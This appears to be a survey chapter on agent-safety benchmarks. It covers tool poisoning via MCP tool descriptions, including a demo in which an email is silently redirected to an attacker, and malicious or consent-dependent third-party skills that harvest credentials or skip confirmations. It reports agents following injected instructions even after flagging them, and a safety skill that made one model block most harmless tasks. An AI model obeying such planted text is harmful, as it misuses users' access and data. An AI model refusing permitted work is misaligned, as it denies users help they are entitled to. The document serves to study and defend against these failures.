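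A faulty tool can change a grader's verdict from fail to pass. In tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, one tool should refuse to add data to a suspended phone line but adds it. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 sequences of actions that trigger this fault. The grader passed all of them, but failed all of them after the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, and the researchers don't claim that any published score is wrong. Their automated checker missed most of the faults they planted to test it, so the other 20 AgentDojo tools may have problems too.

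A benchmark with working tools can still leave out important cases. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for such gaps in three benchmarks of tool-call safety. They turned each benchmark's cases into a short set of safety rules and added the rules to the agent's system prompt. They then generated new cases with the same tools and measured how many still went wrong:

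Uncovered rate = new cases still unsafe with all the rules in place ÷ all new cases

In the main experiments, which used models from 2024, more than 20% of new cases remained unsafe. With GPT-5, a 2025 model, the rate was between about 7% and 13% on the five groups of tasks tested. The benchmarks were no more complete, but GPT-5 was probably better at applying a rule to an unfamiliar case, so the rate reflects the model's ability as well as the benchmark's gaps.

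Language models used as judges can introduce their own errors. Owiredu-Ashley had three of them grade runs on the severity scale, and their grades closely matched those of a rule-based program. But all three gave level 4 to every run that belonged at level 6, because they based the grade on the worst single action and did not account for the escalation.

### Checking the "no skills" condition

SkillsBench compares agent runs with and without skills to measure whether the skills help agents complete tasks. It measures capability, but safety studies make the same kind of comparison. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) audited the benchmark and found that one harness, OpenHands, had added 48 built-in skills to most of the runs the benchmark's maintainers inspected. The built-in skills appeared in 155 of 184 runs that were supposed to have skills and in 4 of 6 that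 were supposed to have none.

Six runs are too few to estimate how often agents in the "no skills" condition had built-in skills. Built-in skills are acceptable in a base agent, which includes whatever its developer supplies, but only some runs had them, so the two conditions could differ by more than the skills under test. In a safety study, built-in skills might give the agent useful guidance or distract it from the installed skill, and either could change the unsafe action rate.

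The audit also found three tasks in which a skill contained grading information missing from the task prompt. In one, the grader accepted only distances calculated with a particular map projection, which was named only in the skill. Part of the skill's apparent benefit may therefore have come from the agent learning how to satisfy the grader. A safety test would have the same problem if a skill mentioned a restriction that the agent without skills never sees.

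Small samples make these effects harder to detect. SkillsBench had at most three runs per condition for each task and configuration. Zhang and Long estimate that, with three runs, even a study of 18 configurations could reliably detect a skill's harm only if it lowered a task's pass rate by about 24 percentage points. With ten runs per condition, the threshold would fall to about 13 points. Safety tests have the same problem. If an agent acts unsafely 20% of the time on some task, three runs will show no unsafe action about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A failure after a skill is installed could then be mistaken for an effect of the skill.

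### What a report has to record

Suppose a report gives the office assistant an unsafe action rate of 10% "with three skills installed". To interpret this, a reader needs the model and harness versions and the full system prompt, which may already contain a warning. In *OpenSkillRisk*, every agent received an instruction to put the user's goal ahead of the skill's instructions and to allow for hidden risks the user might not know about. The agents' scores may therefore be better than they would be without that instruction.

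The reader also needs the full tool configuration, including the agent's permissions and the text of every tool description, skill and script. A list of installed tools isn't enough. Zhang and Long recommend saving the list of skills the agent actually saw in each run. The log should also show which ones the agent opened.

The log should include any actions that the harness blocked or sent to the user for approval, so that a reader can tell whether the model refrained from an action or was prevented from taking it. If the tools were simulated, the report should explain where they behave differently from their descriptions.

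A report of a score has to specify the combination of request and tool text, the event that counted as a failure, the number of runs, the method of judging, and how it treats runs that crashed. *OpenSkillRisk* counts crashed runs as runs without an unsafe action. It reports that the model GLM 5.1 acted unsafely in 18.63% of tasks in Codex and 20.91% in Claude Code, but technical failures ended 8.75% of the Codex runs and only 1.14% of the Claude Code runs. Excluding the crashed runs changes the rates to 20.4% and 21.2%, which removes most of the difference between the two harnesses.

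## Poisoned tool descriptions

Tool poisoning means placing malicious instructions in a tool's description or other metadata, such as the notes that explain its inputs. It can work even if the model never calls the tool. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification*, a disclosure by the security company Invariant Labs on April 1, 2025.

If the bookkeeping company's server became malicious, it could also attack without poisoning a tool description. It could hide an instruction in the notes on an invoice, which the office assistant would read only after searching the invoices. It could run malicious code, perhaps to keep a copy of every search, which would work even if the model behaved well. Or it could offer a tool whose name closely resembles the trusted email tool's, so that the model might pick the wrong one. A misleading name is also metadata, but it contains no instruction and has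 no effect until the model calls the tool.

Researchers don't use the terms "prompt injection" and "tool poisoning" consistently. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a malicious instruction in a tool description "prompt injection". *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool poisoning" for fabricated validation results and puts poisoned descriptions under two other headings. "Tool poisoning" scores from different papers may therefore refer to different attacks.

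### How a tool that is never called can do harm

Legitimate tool descriptions often refer to other tools, for example by telling the model to look up a client's number with one tool before opening the account with another. A model that ignored all such advice would use tools badly, so it has to let one tool's description affect how it uses the others. Nothing in the harness's combined list limits a description to its own tool. A model that treats the whole list as a reliable manual may therefore accept a third party's rule about email as a fact about how email works.

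Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a poisoned tool description on Cursor, a coding agent. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained instructions about email. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker's address. The agent didn't need to call the adding tool, so a log of its calls could show only the trusted email tool.

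This is Hardy's confused deputy again, since the attacker had no access to the user's email but the agent did. Asking the user to approve each call may not help. In another of Invariant Labs' experiments, Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog did not show the full input, which included a private login key.

These demonstrations showed in 2025 that the attack was possible in a popular product, but they could not show how often it would work or which models would resist it.

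### Four benchmarks, all on older models

Four benchmarks have since tried to measure this. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) focus on poisoned descriptions. MCP Security Bench and *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cover many attacks on agents that use MCP, including poisoned descriptions. Three of the four papers were published in 2026, but every model tested is from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't cover newer models.

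| Benchmark | What was real | What was staged | Who wrote the malicious text | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MCPTox | The tool lists of 45 public servers, with 353 tools | A poisoned tool added to the prompt, for a single turn | GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 drafted it from the researchers' examples, and people checked it | The model requested a call to a legitimate tool that would do the harm |
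| Zhang and colleagues, MCP Security Bench | 304 working tools from 25 servers, which the agent could run | A workspace with planted data, and 405 attack tools made by altering the real ones | The researchers, using fixed rules for each type of attack | The workspace had changed as the attacker wanted |
| Zong and colleagues, MCP-SafetyBench | MCP servers and tasks that take several turns | One attack per task, on the server, in the harness or in the user's message | The researchers wrote templates, Cursor filled them in, and people reviewed the results | A program found signs of that attack in the record of the run |
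| Liu and colleagues, *When the Manual Lies* | An existing harness, Cline, whose tool calls really ran | A sandbox with dummy sensitive files, and a server with 32 poisoned tools | The researchers | Files and logs in the sandbox showed the harm, and a person confirmed it |

MCPTox has 1,312 cases in the 2025 preprint and 1,348 in the version that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) published through the AAAI. Its 20 "agents" are 16 models, four of which ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attack success rate averaged 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

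The models rarely refused. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned description, but in 18.9% of failed attacks it called the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues counted these calls as failures because their attack was supposed to work through legitimate tools, but calling the poisoned tool is hardly resistance. The published success rates may therefore understate how often the description influenced the model. They may also overstate the harm, because a requested call might have failed or been stopped by a permission check.

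MCP Security Bench combines 65 ordinary user tasks with six harmful goals and 12 attack types to make 2,000 cases. Its 405 attack tools include some with altered names, inputs or outputs, as well as some with altered descriptions. The attack success rate averaged 40.35% across the ten models and all 12 attack types. When the attack was only a malicious instruction in a tool's description, the rate averaged 20.21%, ranging from 0% for Llama 3.3 70B to 66.89% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The 40.35% average doesn't measure tool poisoning alone, because much of it comes from other attacks, such as tools that request information they have no reason to collect.

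Results from the same benchmark show why evaluators need to test descriptions separately from tool output. GPT-4o mini followed malicious descriptions in 2.62% of cases, but followed tool output that impersonated the user in 91.80%. GPT-5 followed the descriptions in 48.85% of cases and the impersonating output in 0.33%. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap on Qwen3-8B. Malicious text from an older benchmark of tool outputs worked in at most 0.1% of cases when they put it in descriptions, while text written for descriptions worked in 14.0% without reasoning and 41.8% with it. A good prompt injection score, whether from a developer or an outside tester, is therefore weak evidence that a model resists malicious descriptions unless the test included them.

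MCP-SafetyBench has 245 cases in five domains: finance, navigation, code repositories, browser use and web search. The agent can take up to 20 steps, so an attack has more opportunities to take effect than in MCPTox's single turn. Overall attack success ranged from 29.80% for Qwen3-235B to 48.16% for o4-mini. Descriptions that redirected the agent to a different tool succeeded in 70.63% of runs, while the other forms of tool poisoning averaged 19.05%.

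MCP-SafetyBench has 20 attack types but only about 12 cases per type, so these narrower rates are rough. The overall scores also include attacks inside the harness, where the attacker alters messages to or from the model. These attacks succeeded in 81.94% of runs, and one of them succeeded every time against all 13 models. A model may have no way to detect a forged message from its own harness, so part of the overall score measures the system around the model.

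*When the Manual Lies* reports by far the highest rates. Liu and colleagues ran each of their 32 cases five times on eight models, and the average attack success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The malicious instruction was in the tool's description, not its code, so the harm depended on the model following it. The agents also completed the user's own request in at least 91.8% of cases, which means many users would have noticed nothing wrong. Attacks succeeded more often with poisoned versions of familiar tools (95.2%) than with new tools (82.8%).

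Some DeepSeek and Claude agents noticed the damage afterward and tried to undo it, for example by restoring a file. This can help when a file has been deleted, but an agent can't take back a payroll spreadsheet that has already left the firm.

Results differ so much between benchmarks because each uses its own malicious texts, harness and test of success. Claude 4 Sonnet's attack success rate for poisoned descriptions was 66.89% in MCP Security Bench and 89.7% in *When the Manual Lies*. Neither number is the model's true vulnerability. Within a benchmark, however, every model faces the same texts, so large differences in the results probably reflect differences between the models themselves.

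### Tests of 2026 models

The largest test of recent models took place in July 2026. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) covered all 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of building an agent. Eleven of the 12 were frameworks, meaning software libraries that supply most of a harness, and the other was a plain connection to the model. In each combination, the agent had five legitimate tools, a harmless request and access to a folder with a planted secret, while a malicious server supplied poisoned text. That text was in the tool description in 26 of the 45 scenarios, and in places such as input notes and tool output in the rest.

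The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, but it varied widely by model. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 1.9% against Claude Sonnet 5, 12.4% against GPT-5.5 and 24.3% against GLM-5. The highest rate was 49.7%, against Amazon Nova Pro, a model from 2024.

The framework usually made little difference to the average. None of the 12 setups checked descriptions for malicious instructions, and nine had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Two had lower rates for incidental reasons. Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked some attacks before the model saw them, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call the attacks needed. The researchers reported the problem to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

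Shaikh and Montaruli counted a run as vulnerable if the agent sent a tool call containing the attacker's address or the secret, opened the planted file, or contacted the attacker's server. But the secret reached that server in only 255 runs, or 2.8% of those with a verdict. The other failures weren't necessarily harmless, because in 1,067 of them the agent gave the attacker's address to a tool on the malicious server, and that tool was a dummy that recorded the call and sent nothing on.

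Fable 5's score comes from two failures in 465 counted runs. In most of its other runs, the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model wrote anything, and the study excluded these. Counting the blocked runs as failures would raise the rate to 13.5%, but a blocked request is hardly a successful attack. It might still leave the user's task undone, such as sending a reminder.

Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those runs it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. An evaluator who looked only for warnings would have scored these four runs as successes.

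### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

All four older benchmarks suggest that stronger models are easier to attack through their tools. Liu and colleagues call this the "Paradox of Capability". Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and a model that attends to every detail of a tool's description will also pick up the malicious part, which a weaker model might skip or lose track of.

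There is some evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8% on the same test cases. Across the 13 models in MCP-SafetyBench, those that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks (correlation −0.572, p = 0.041).

But an attack succeeds only if the model both accepts the instruction and manages to carry it out:

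Attack success rate = share of runs in which the model accepts the instruction × share of those runs in which it completes the harmful action

Suppose a weak model accepts the instruction in 80% of runs but can complete the action in only 30% of those, for an attack success rate of 24%. If a strong model accepts the instruction in 40% of runs and completes the action in 95% of those, its rate is 38%. The strong model looks more vulnerable even though it is better at judging whose instructions to follow. Liu and colleagues recognize part of this problem, noting that weaker models sometimes "failed safely" because they couldn't follow the steps of the attack.

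Birhan and colleagues provide a likely example from 2026. They ran nine models in a fixed harness, with 15 trials per model for each attack. In one attack, a poisoned description called for unnecessary extra tool calls. This attack never succeeded against two small models, each with about 3 billion parameters, but it succeeded against the seven larger models in 40% to 80% of trials. The small models' result probably doesn't reflect better judgment, since both failed most of the benchmark's attacks overall. They may have been unable to make the extra calls.

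The older benchmarks are also inconsistent about which models count as capable. MCPTox describes Phi-4, which had a rate of 70.2%, as one of the more powerful models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had less than half that rate. Among the Qwen3 models with reasoning on, the rate showed no clear trend with size: 41.8% at 8 billion parameters, 27.1% at 14 billion, 58.5% at 32 billion and 50.6% at 235 billion. *When the Manual Lies* relies largely on reputation, treating GPT-4o as the best reasoner in a group that included DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

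MCP Security Bench offers only weak evidence that models that complete more user tasks are more vulnerable to poisoned tool descriptions. Its published figures give a correlation of about 0.81 between the share of user tasks a model completed and its attack success rate across all 12 attack types. For description attacks alone, the correlation falls to about 0.31, which chance could easily produce with ten models. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the fewest tasks and had the second-highest attack success rate for malicious descriptions.

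Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models either (p = 0.78). They suggest that models may be more exposed in financial tasks because they get further in those tasks and so make more tool calls that an attack could hijack. If so, a stronger model might fail more often over a whole task even if it is no more vulnerable at any one step.

Tests of 2026 models don't show that the paradox holds generally. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, Anthropic's three newest models each failed in less than 2% of runs, compared with 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. By contrast, Mistral Large 3 failed in 43.7% of runs, about twice the rate of Mistral Large 2, and also did worse than a much smaller Mistral model. All the Mistral models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover the company's current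 ones.

The strongest models Birhan and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they complied with a poisoned description that tried to change the user's inputs. Claude Opus 4.7 never complied, while Gemini 3.1 complied every time. GPT-5.5 complied in 10 of 15 trials, but in only one of five when the researchers repeated the attack in a separate experiment, so small differences in these rates mean little.

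*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tests tools that web pages offer to agents, compares two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Five of its attacks relied on the wording of the tool's description. On three of these, the newer models called the malicious tool 13 to 18 percentage points less often on average than the older ones. On the other two, the average rate was unchanged. Results also differed by developer. On one attack, the rate fell from 75% to 38% between the older and newer Claude models but rose from 72% to 78% between the two GPT models.

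Studies of prompt injection in general find no simple relationship between a model's capability and its vulnerability. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a lower attack success rate for GPT-5.4 (12.6%) than for the older GPT-5 (26.3%), but the smaller GPT-5 Nano had the lowest of the three (8.4%). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) used data from a public competition to compare attack success rates with scores on a difficult science exam. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation was weak and not significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). A model's family and training recipe seemed to matter more.

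The paradox may have held for some models from 2024 and 2025, in tests where the model needed some skill to carry out the attack, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a new model will behave. A weak model's low score is also not reassuring unless the evaluator checks that the model could have carried out the attack.

DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, failed in 90.0% of runs in *When the Manual Lies* and 70.9% in MCPTox, but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. In that study, its rate was identical in all nine frameworks that had similar averages. This is odd if the model was evaluating each instruction separately, and one possibility is that it made few tool calls of any kind in those setups.

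### How often a user meets a poisoned tool

The researchers in these studies measured every rate after installing a poisoned tool. For the office manager, the chance of harm also depends on whether anyone has poisoned the bookkeeping server and whether the assistant can access anything the attacker wants. Birhan and colleagues make the same point about their own scores, which measure susceptibility after an attack arrives but not how common, difficult or expensive such attacks are.

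An agent with a better benchmark score can still be compromised more often if more of its sessions include poisoned tools, which the score doesn't measure. Suppose one firm's agent obeys half of all poisoned descriptions, but only one in 10,000 of its sessions includes a poisoned tool. It would be compromised in one session in 20,000. Another firm's agent obeys only 2%, but the staff install tools so freely that one session in 100 includes a poisoned one. That agent would be compromised in one session in 5,000, four times as often.

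A benchmark average doesn't represent the attacks users face, either, because it depends on how many cases of each type the researchers included, and they didn't choose those numbers to match what attackers do. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't optimize their malicious texts against any particular defense. An attacker could keep revising a description until it worked on a popular agent, and a model that resisted every text in a fixed set might still follow the revised one.

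The studies show that text in a tool's description can make an agent misuse other, trustworthy tools, and that some models resist the same text far better than others. Estimating the risk to users also requires counting how many of the tools people install are poisoned.

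## Third-party skills that lead agents into unsafe actions

A skill is a set of instructions for an agent to follow, so a harmful line can look much like the legitimate lines around it. It can be harder to spot than, for example, an instruction about payroll in the description of an unrelated tool. Many defenses against prompt injection look for instructions where there should only be data. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't work on skills, because they are supposed to contain instructions and a defense has to determine whether any of them are harmful.

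Skills are also long, and they often include code. In the OpenSkillRisk benchmark, Liu and colleagues recorded where the evidence of danger appeared in each skill. In 68 of the 124 skills whose danger depends on the user's consent, the evidence was split between prose and code, or between SKILL.md and other files. A reviewer who read only the prose in SKILL.md would have missed some of it.

Agents don't always read a skill's code before running it. In tests on 2025 models, Schmotz and colleagues found that context-dependent attacks succeeded in 71.8% of runs when the harmful part was in a bundled script, compared with 53.8% when it was in SKILL.md. In many cases the model ran the script without checking it.

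A user who installs a skill agrees to more than one use of it. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes installation, unlike a prompt, as a standing authorization. The manager who installs the reminder skill in October is still authorizing it in March, when everyone may have forgotten what it contains.

### The same instruction with and without permission

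Schmotz and colleagues planted harmful instructions in 23 otherwise legitimate skills and combined them with ordinary tasks to make 202 test pairs. In 76 pairs, the instruction is one that no agent should follow, such as deleting the user's files. In the other 126, whether the agent should follow the instruction depends on context. For example, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to copy each finished document to a backup server. Copying the files is sensible if the user's company runs the server, but theft if a stranger does.

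To settle such cases, the researchers ran each context-dependent instruction under three conditions. The system prompt contained a policy authorizing the action, a policy forbidding it, or no policy. The skill's text stayed the same, so an agent that understood authorization should have obeyed in the first condition and refused in the second.

With no policy, the agents followed context-dependent instructions in 41.0% of runs (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash). Schmotz and colleagues accept that an agent with no policy is in an ambiguous position, so the results with an explicit policy are more worrying. Averaged over three of the models, agents still followed the instruction in 26.1% of runs when the policy forbade it. Explicit permission made them no more likely to act, since they followed the instruction in 43.1% of runs when the policy authorized it and 46.8% when there was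 no policy.

The obviously harmful instructions succeeded in 8.5% of runs against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68.3% against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are historical. The three conditions are still useful because they distinguish an agent that considers whether an action is permitted from one that is merely timid or obedient.

### Harm that depends on the files around a skill

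A skill can also mislead an agent in combination with other files. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 cases built on 47 tasks from SkillsBench, the capability benchmark. Each case leaves the user's request essentially unchanged but alters the skill and adds supporting material, such as notes, scripts or stored memories.

In one case, the user asks the agent to find fraudulent invoices. A planted note and an altered skill suggest that somebody has already explained the mismatched bank details on certain pages. If the agent believes this, it leaves those invoices out of a report that otherwise looks fine, so the office manager would have no reason to suspect anything.

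Each case has its own program that checks the finished files for one specific harm, in this example a missing invoice. The check doesn't rely on a language model to grade the result, but it can detect only the harm the researchers anticipated.

Across nine pairings of harness and model, the rate of unsafe behavior ranged from 15.5% of cases (Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code) to 50.3% (GLM-5.1 in Codex). The average was 58.7% for cases built on misleading context, like the fraud report, 49.3% for cases in which the agent exceeded its authority, and 19.2% for cases that tampered with the software the agent runs. The low rate for tampering seems to conflict with the earlier finding that scripts are more dangerous than text, but Schmotz and colleagues' scripts came with the skill and looked like part of the job, whereas many of these cases required the agent to accept changes to its working environment.

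When Jin and colleagues traced successful attacks, they found that runs in the Codex harness more often went wrong early, when the agent accepted a bad instruction, while runs in Claude Code more often went wrong later, as the agent carried out the work or wrote the results. The harness's effect also depended on the model. GLM-5.1 did much better in Claude Code than in Codex, but MiniMax-M2.7 did about equally well in both.

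Completing the user's task did not mean that an agent had acted safely. GPT-5.5 in Codex fully completed the task in 66 cases, more than any other pairing of model and harness, but in 23 of those cases it also carried out the harmful action.

The overall attack success rates seem fairly stable. When the researchers ran 60 of the cases three times on GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 of them. Results for smaller groups of cases were less reliable. Attacks involving leaked or corrupted output succeeded in two of ten cases on the first run and six of ten on each of the other two.

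Removing the planted supporting files from the same 60 cases reduced the number of successful attacks from about 26 to 15. In the 20 cases where the files were essential to the attack, the number fell from about 11 to one. A test that planted only text in SKILL.md would therefore miss some of the danger.

### Skills that people had already published

Researchers supplied the harmful material in both of those benchmarks. For OpenSkillRisk, Liu and colleagues instead collected 175,891 English-language skills that were on two public marketplaces, SkillsMP and Skills.rest, by March 20, 2026. A rule-based scanner and two rounds of review by language models reduced these to about 1,800 candidates. The researchers sampled from the candidates, checked the sample with a stronger model and then by hand, and kept 263. They excluded skills that openly advertised abuse because they wanted skills that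 looked useful.

Of the 263 skills, 139 are unconditionally malicious. One of these offers to set up monitoring for a company's servers but also directs the agent to collect login keys from the user's home folder. The other 124 are context-dependent, meaning their risky action would be acceptable if the user had explicitly agreed to it. For example, a user asks for a guide based on internal documents, and the skill sends the text to an outside service that may charge a fee. The agent should ask the user before sending anything.

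An AI agent drafted a task for each skill, including a harmless request, working files, a fake home folder containing made-up credentials, and local stand-ins for outside services. The researchers used trial runs to check that the danger could arise and that an agent could do the task without it, and people reviewed the final tasks. The request usually included an instruction to use the skill, which ensured that the agent being tested would encounter the danger, but in ordinary use an agent might never open the skill.

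Liu and colleagues tested 15 pairings of 13 models with three harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI), with one run per task. A language model judged each run from the agent's answer, the files it produced and the stand-ins' records. Attempts counted as unsafe even if a stand-in blocked them.

The rate of unsafe behavior ranged from 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 52.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, in Gemini CLI, even though the system prompt warned the agents about hidden risks.

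The skills caused much of this behavior. When the researchers gave three models the same tasks without the skills, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's unsafe rate fell from 29.5% to 2.2% on the malicious set and from 50.0% to 16.1% on the context-dependent set. So an agent can overstep even without a skill, for example by reading a sensitive file it didn't need.

### Five ways of responding to a risky skill

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs into five types of behavior, plus technical failures. The table shows six of the 15 pairings, with percentages rounded.

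| Model and harness | Proceeded without noticing | Noticed but proceeded | Warned and gave up | Warned and finished safely | Finished safely without a warning | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 14% | 3% | 22% | 54% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 17% | 3% | 0% | 74% | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 18% | 3% | 17% | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 19% | 8% | 0% | 64% | 7% | 2% |
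| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 25% | 7% | 5% | 40% | 21% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | 49% | 4% | 0% | 16% | 26% | 5% |

The second type, in which the agent notices the risk and proceeds, is the strangest but was fairly rare. On average across the 15 pairings, agents proceeded without noticing the risk in about 24% of runs and noticed it but proceeded in about 4%, so most of the unsafe behavior came from agents not noticing the risk.

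Better risk recognition won't prevent every unsafe action. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned users in 73% of runs, well above average, but 21 of its 70 unsafe runs occurred even though it had recognized the risk.

Claude Haiku 4.5 often avoided the danger without mentioning it. The manager would get the reminders but still have a malicious skill installed, and it might succeed the next time. It's also hard to tell whether a silent agent recognized the danger or just never reached the harmful step.

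Making agents more suspicious can also lead them to block harmless tasks. When the researchers loaded a safety skill they had written before the risky one, Haiku's unsafe rate fell from 20.5% to 7.2%, but it also needlessly blocked 60% of 40 tasks with harmless skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro's unsafe rate fell from 32.3% to 14.5%, and it blocked only 17.5% of the harmless tasks. The safety skill helped much less when agents had to decide for themselves whether to open it, perhaps because an agent that hasn't noticed a risk has no reason to look for advice about it.

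### Risks that depend on consent

The average unsafe rate was 22.0% for malicious skills and 35.6% for context-dependent ones. The difference was much larger for some of the best models. GPT-5.4 acted unsafely with 5 of the 139 malicious skills and 46 of the 124 context-dependent ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so with 10 and 35, respectively. These models were good at spotting plainly malicious skills, and most of their failures concerned what the user had agreed to. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, acting unsafely with 70% of malicious skills and 34% of context-dependent ones.

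A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of context-dependent and malicious skills. Liu and colleagues drew their sample from a pool of candidates in which context-dependent skills outnumbered malicious ones by about ten to one. If the benchmark had kept that ratio and each group's unsafe rate had stayed the same, GPT-5.4's overall unsafe rate would have been about 34% instead of 19%.

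The results also varied by type of risk:

| Type of risk | What the skill leads the agent to do | Unsafe runs | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority expansion | Gain new logins or permissions | 50.0% | 31.6% |
| Control-plane hijacking | Change how it makes decisions, for example by skipping confirmations | 49.7% | 19.0% |
| Data harvesting | Read private data | 34.6% | 57.0% |
| External state manipulation | Change outside systems or accounts | 32.8% | 54.5% |
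| Persistence implantation | Leave something behind that affects later sessions | 25.0% | 62.8% |
| Outbound exfiltration | Send private data elsewhere | 18.5% | 70.1% |
| Execution bootstrapping | Download or run extra code | 15.8% | 66.2% |

Agents were fairly good at noticing when data was about to be sent out or unfamiliar code was about to run, but poor at noticing changes to their own permissions or rules. A line telling the office assistant to send letters without showing drafts would probably count as control-plane hijacking, though it looks like ordinary workflow advice. The 49.7% is a rough figure because the published rates imply that the benchmark contains only about 13 skills of this type.

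Some of the variation between types reflects how obvious the harm was. Agents harvested data in 12.8% of runs when the skill was plainly malicious, but in 54.8% when collecting the data looked like part of the task.

One objection is that the context-dependent results partly reflect a disagreement about consent. Some users would say that asking the agent to use a skill authorizes whatever the skill normally does. OpenSkillRisk takes a stricter view, in which asking for a guide doesn't authorize sending internal documents to a stranger. That seems right for the documents, but less clear for something like a routine error report.

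Using a different judge doesn't remove the gap. Three language models judged GPT-5.4's context-dependent runs and put its unsafe rate at 33.9%, 37.1% and 39.5%, all far above its 3.6% for malicious skills. However, all three were given the same description of safe behavior, so their agreement doesn't show that the description matches what users would want. Skill-Inject avoids this problem by stating in the system prompt what the user's organization allows, although few real users write such policies.

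### Synthetic and collected skills

Researchers who write the harmful text themselves can change one instruction and keep everything else fixed. They also know exactly what harm to check for and can include dangers that are rare in public skills. Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrap*, scanned about 13,000 skills from the registry ClawHub and found that a few kinds of risk dominated. For their benchmark, they took ten malicious tasks from real skills and constructed 81 more to give all 16 of their risk categories reasonable coverage. They acknowledge that the results can't show how common each harm is.

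Synthetic skills are also only as hard to detect as their writers make them. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,826 of them. Gemini CLI tried to carry out the malicious command in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in about 72% to 74%. The agents explicitly recognized a threat in 2% of runs. In OpenSkillRisk, Gemini CLI's unsafe rates were between 27% and 53%, depending on the model. The two studies also differ in their prompts and scoring, so the skills may not explain the whole gap.

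Collected skills show what people publish, including risky habits that no attacker intended. A researcher inventing attacks might not think of a helpful documentation skill that sends every draft to a paid service. But OpenSkillRisk includes a skill only if a scanner and several language models flag it as suspicious, so the best-hidden malicious skills may be missing. Of its 139 malicious skills, 137 came from a single source, SkillsMP. The skills also differ in length, subject and code, so it is hard to tell which feature misled the agent. The researchers still invented the requests and files, and they adjusted them until the danger could arise.

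A skill of either kind doesn't test an agent that never reaches its harmful part. Zhuang and colleagues recorded such cases separately. With only basic tools and no full harness, GPT-5.4-mini carried out 43 of their 91 attacks and refused none. Another 38 runs showed no sign of the attack, and counting them as successful resistance would have greatly overstated how well the model resists attacks. *SkillHarm*, a benchmark of 879 attacks across 71 skills, likewise attributes many apparent attack failures to agents that never engaged with the poisoned file.

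### Newer models

Developers have since released successors to most of the models tested in Skill-Inject, SkillSafetyBench and OpenSkillRisk. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested some of the newer models. In 60 of its tasks, the agent can inspect, choose and reconfigure skills, for example when an update has replaced the approved version. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal.

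GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 96.7% of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 in 88.3%, GLM-5.3 in 80.0% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 56.7%. Sonnet 4.6 completed 51 of the 60 tasks, but in 17 of those it also achieved the attacker's goal. Sonnet 5's higher score suggests progress over Sonnet 4.6, at least on this kind of task.

GPT-6-Luna succeeded in only 31.7%, but for a different reason. Its low score reflects unfinished tasks more than vulnerability. It completed just a third of the tasks even when nothing was wrong with the skills, and it never completed a task when the attack succeeded.

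SkillLifeBench mostly measures how well agents manage versions, permissions and workflows. The model gets a skill's interface but not its source code, so a high score doesn't show that the model would question a bad instruction in SKILL.md.

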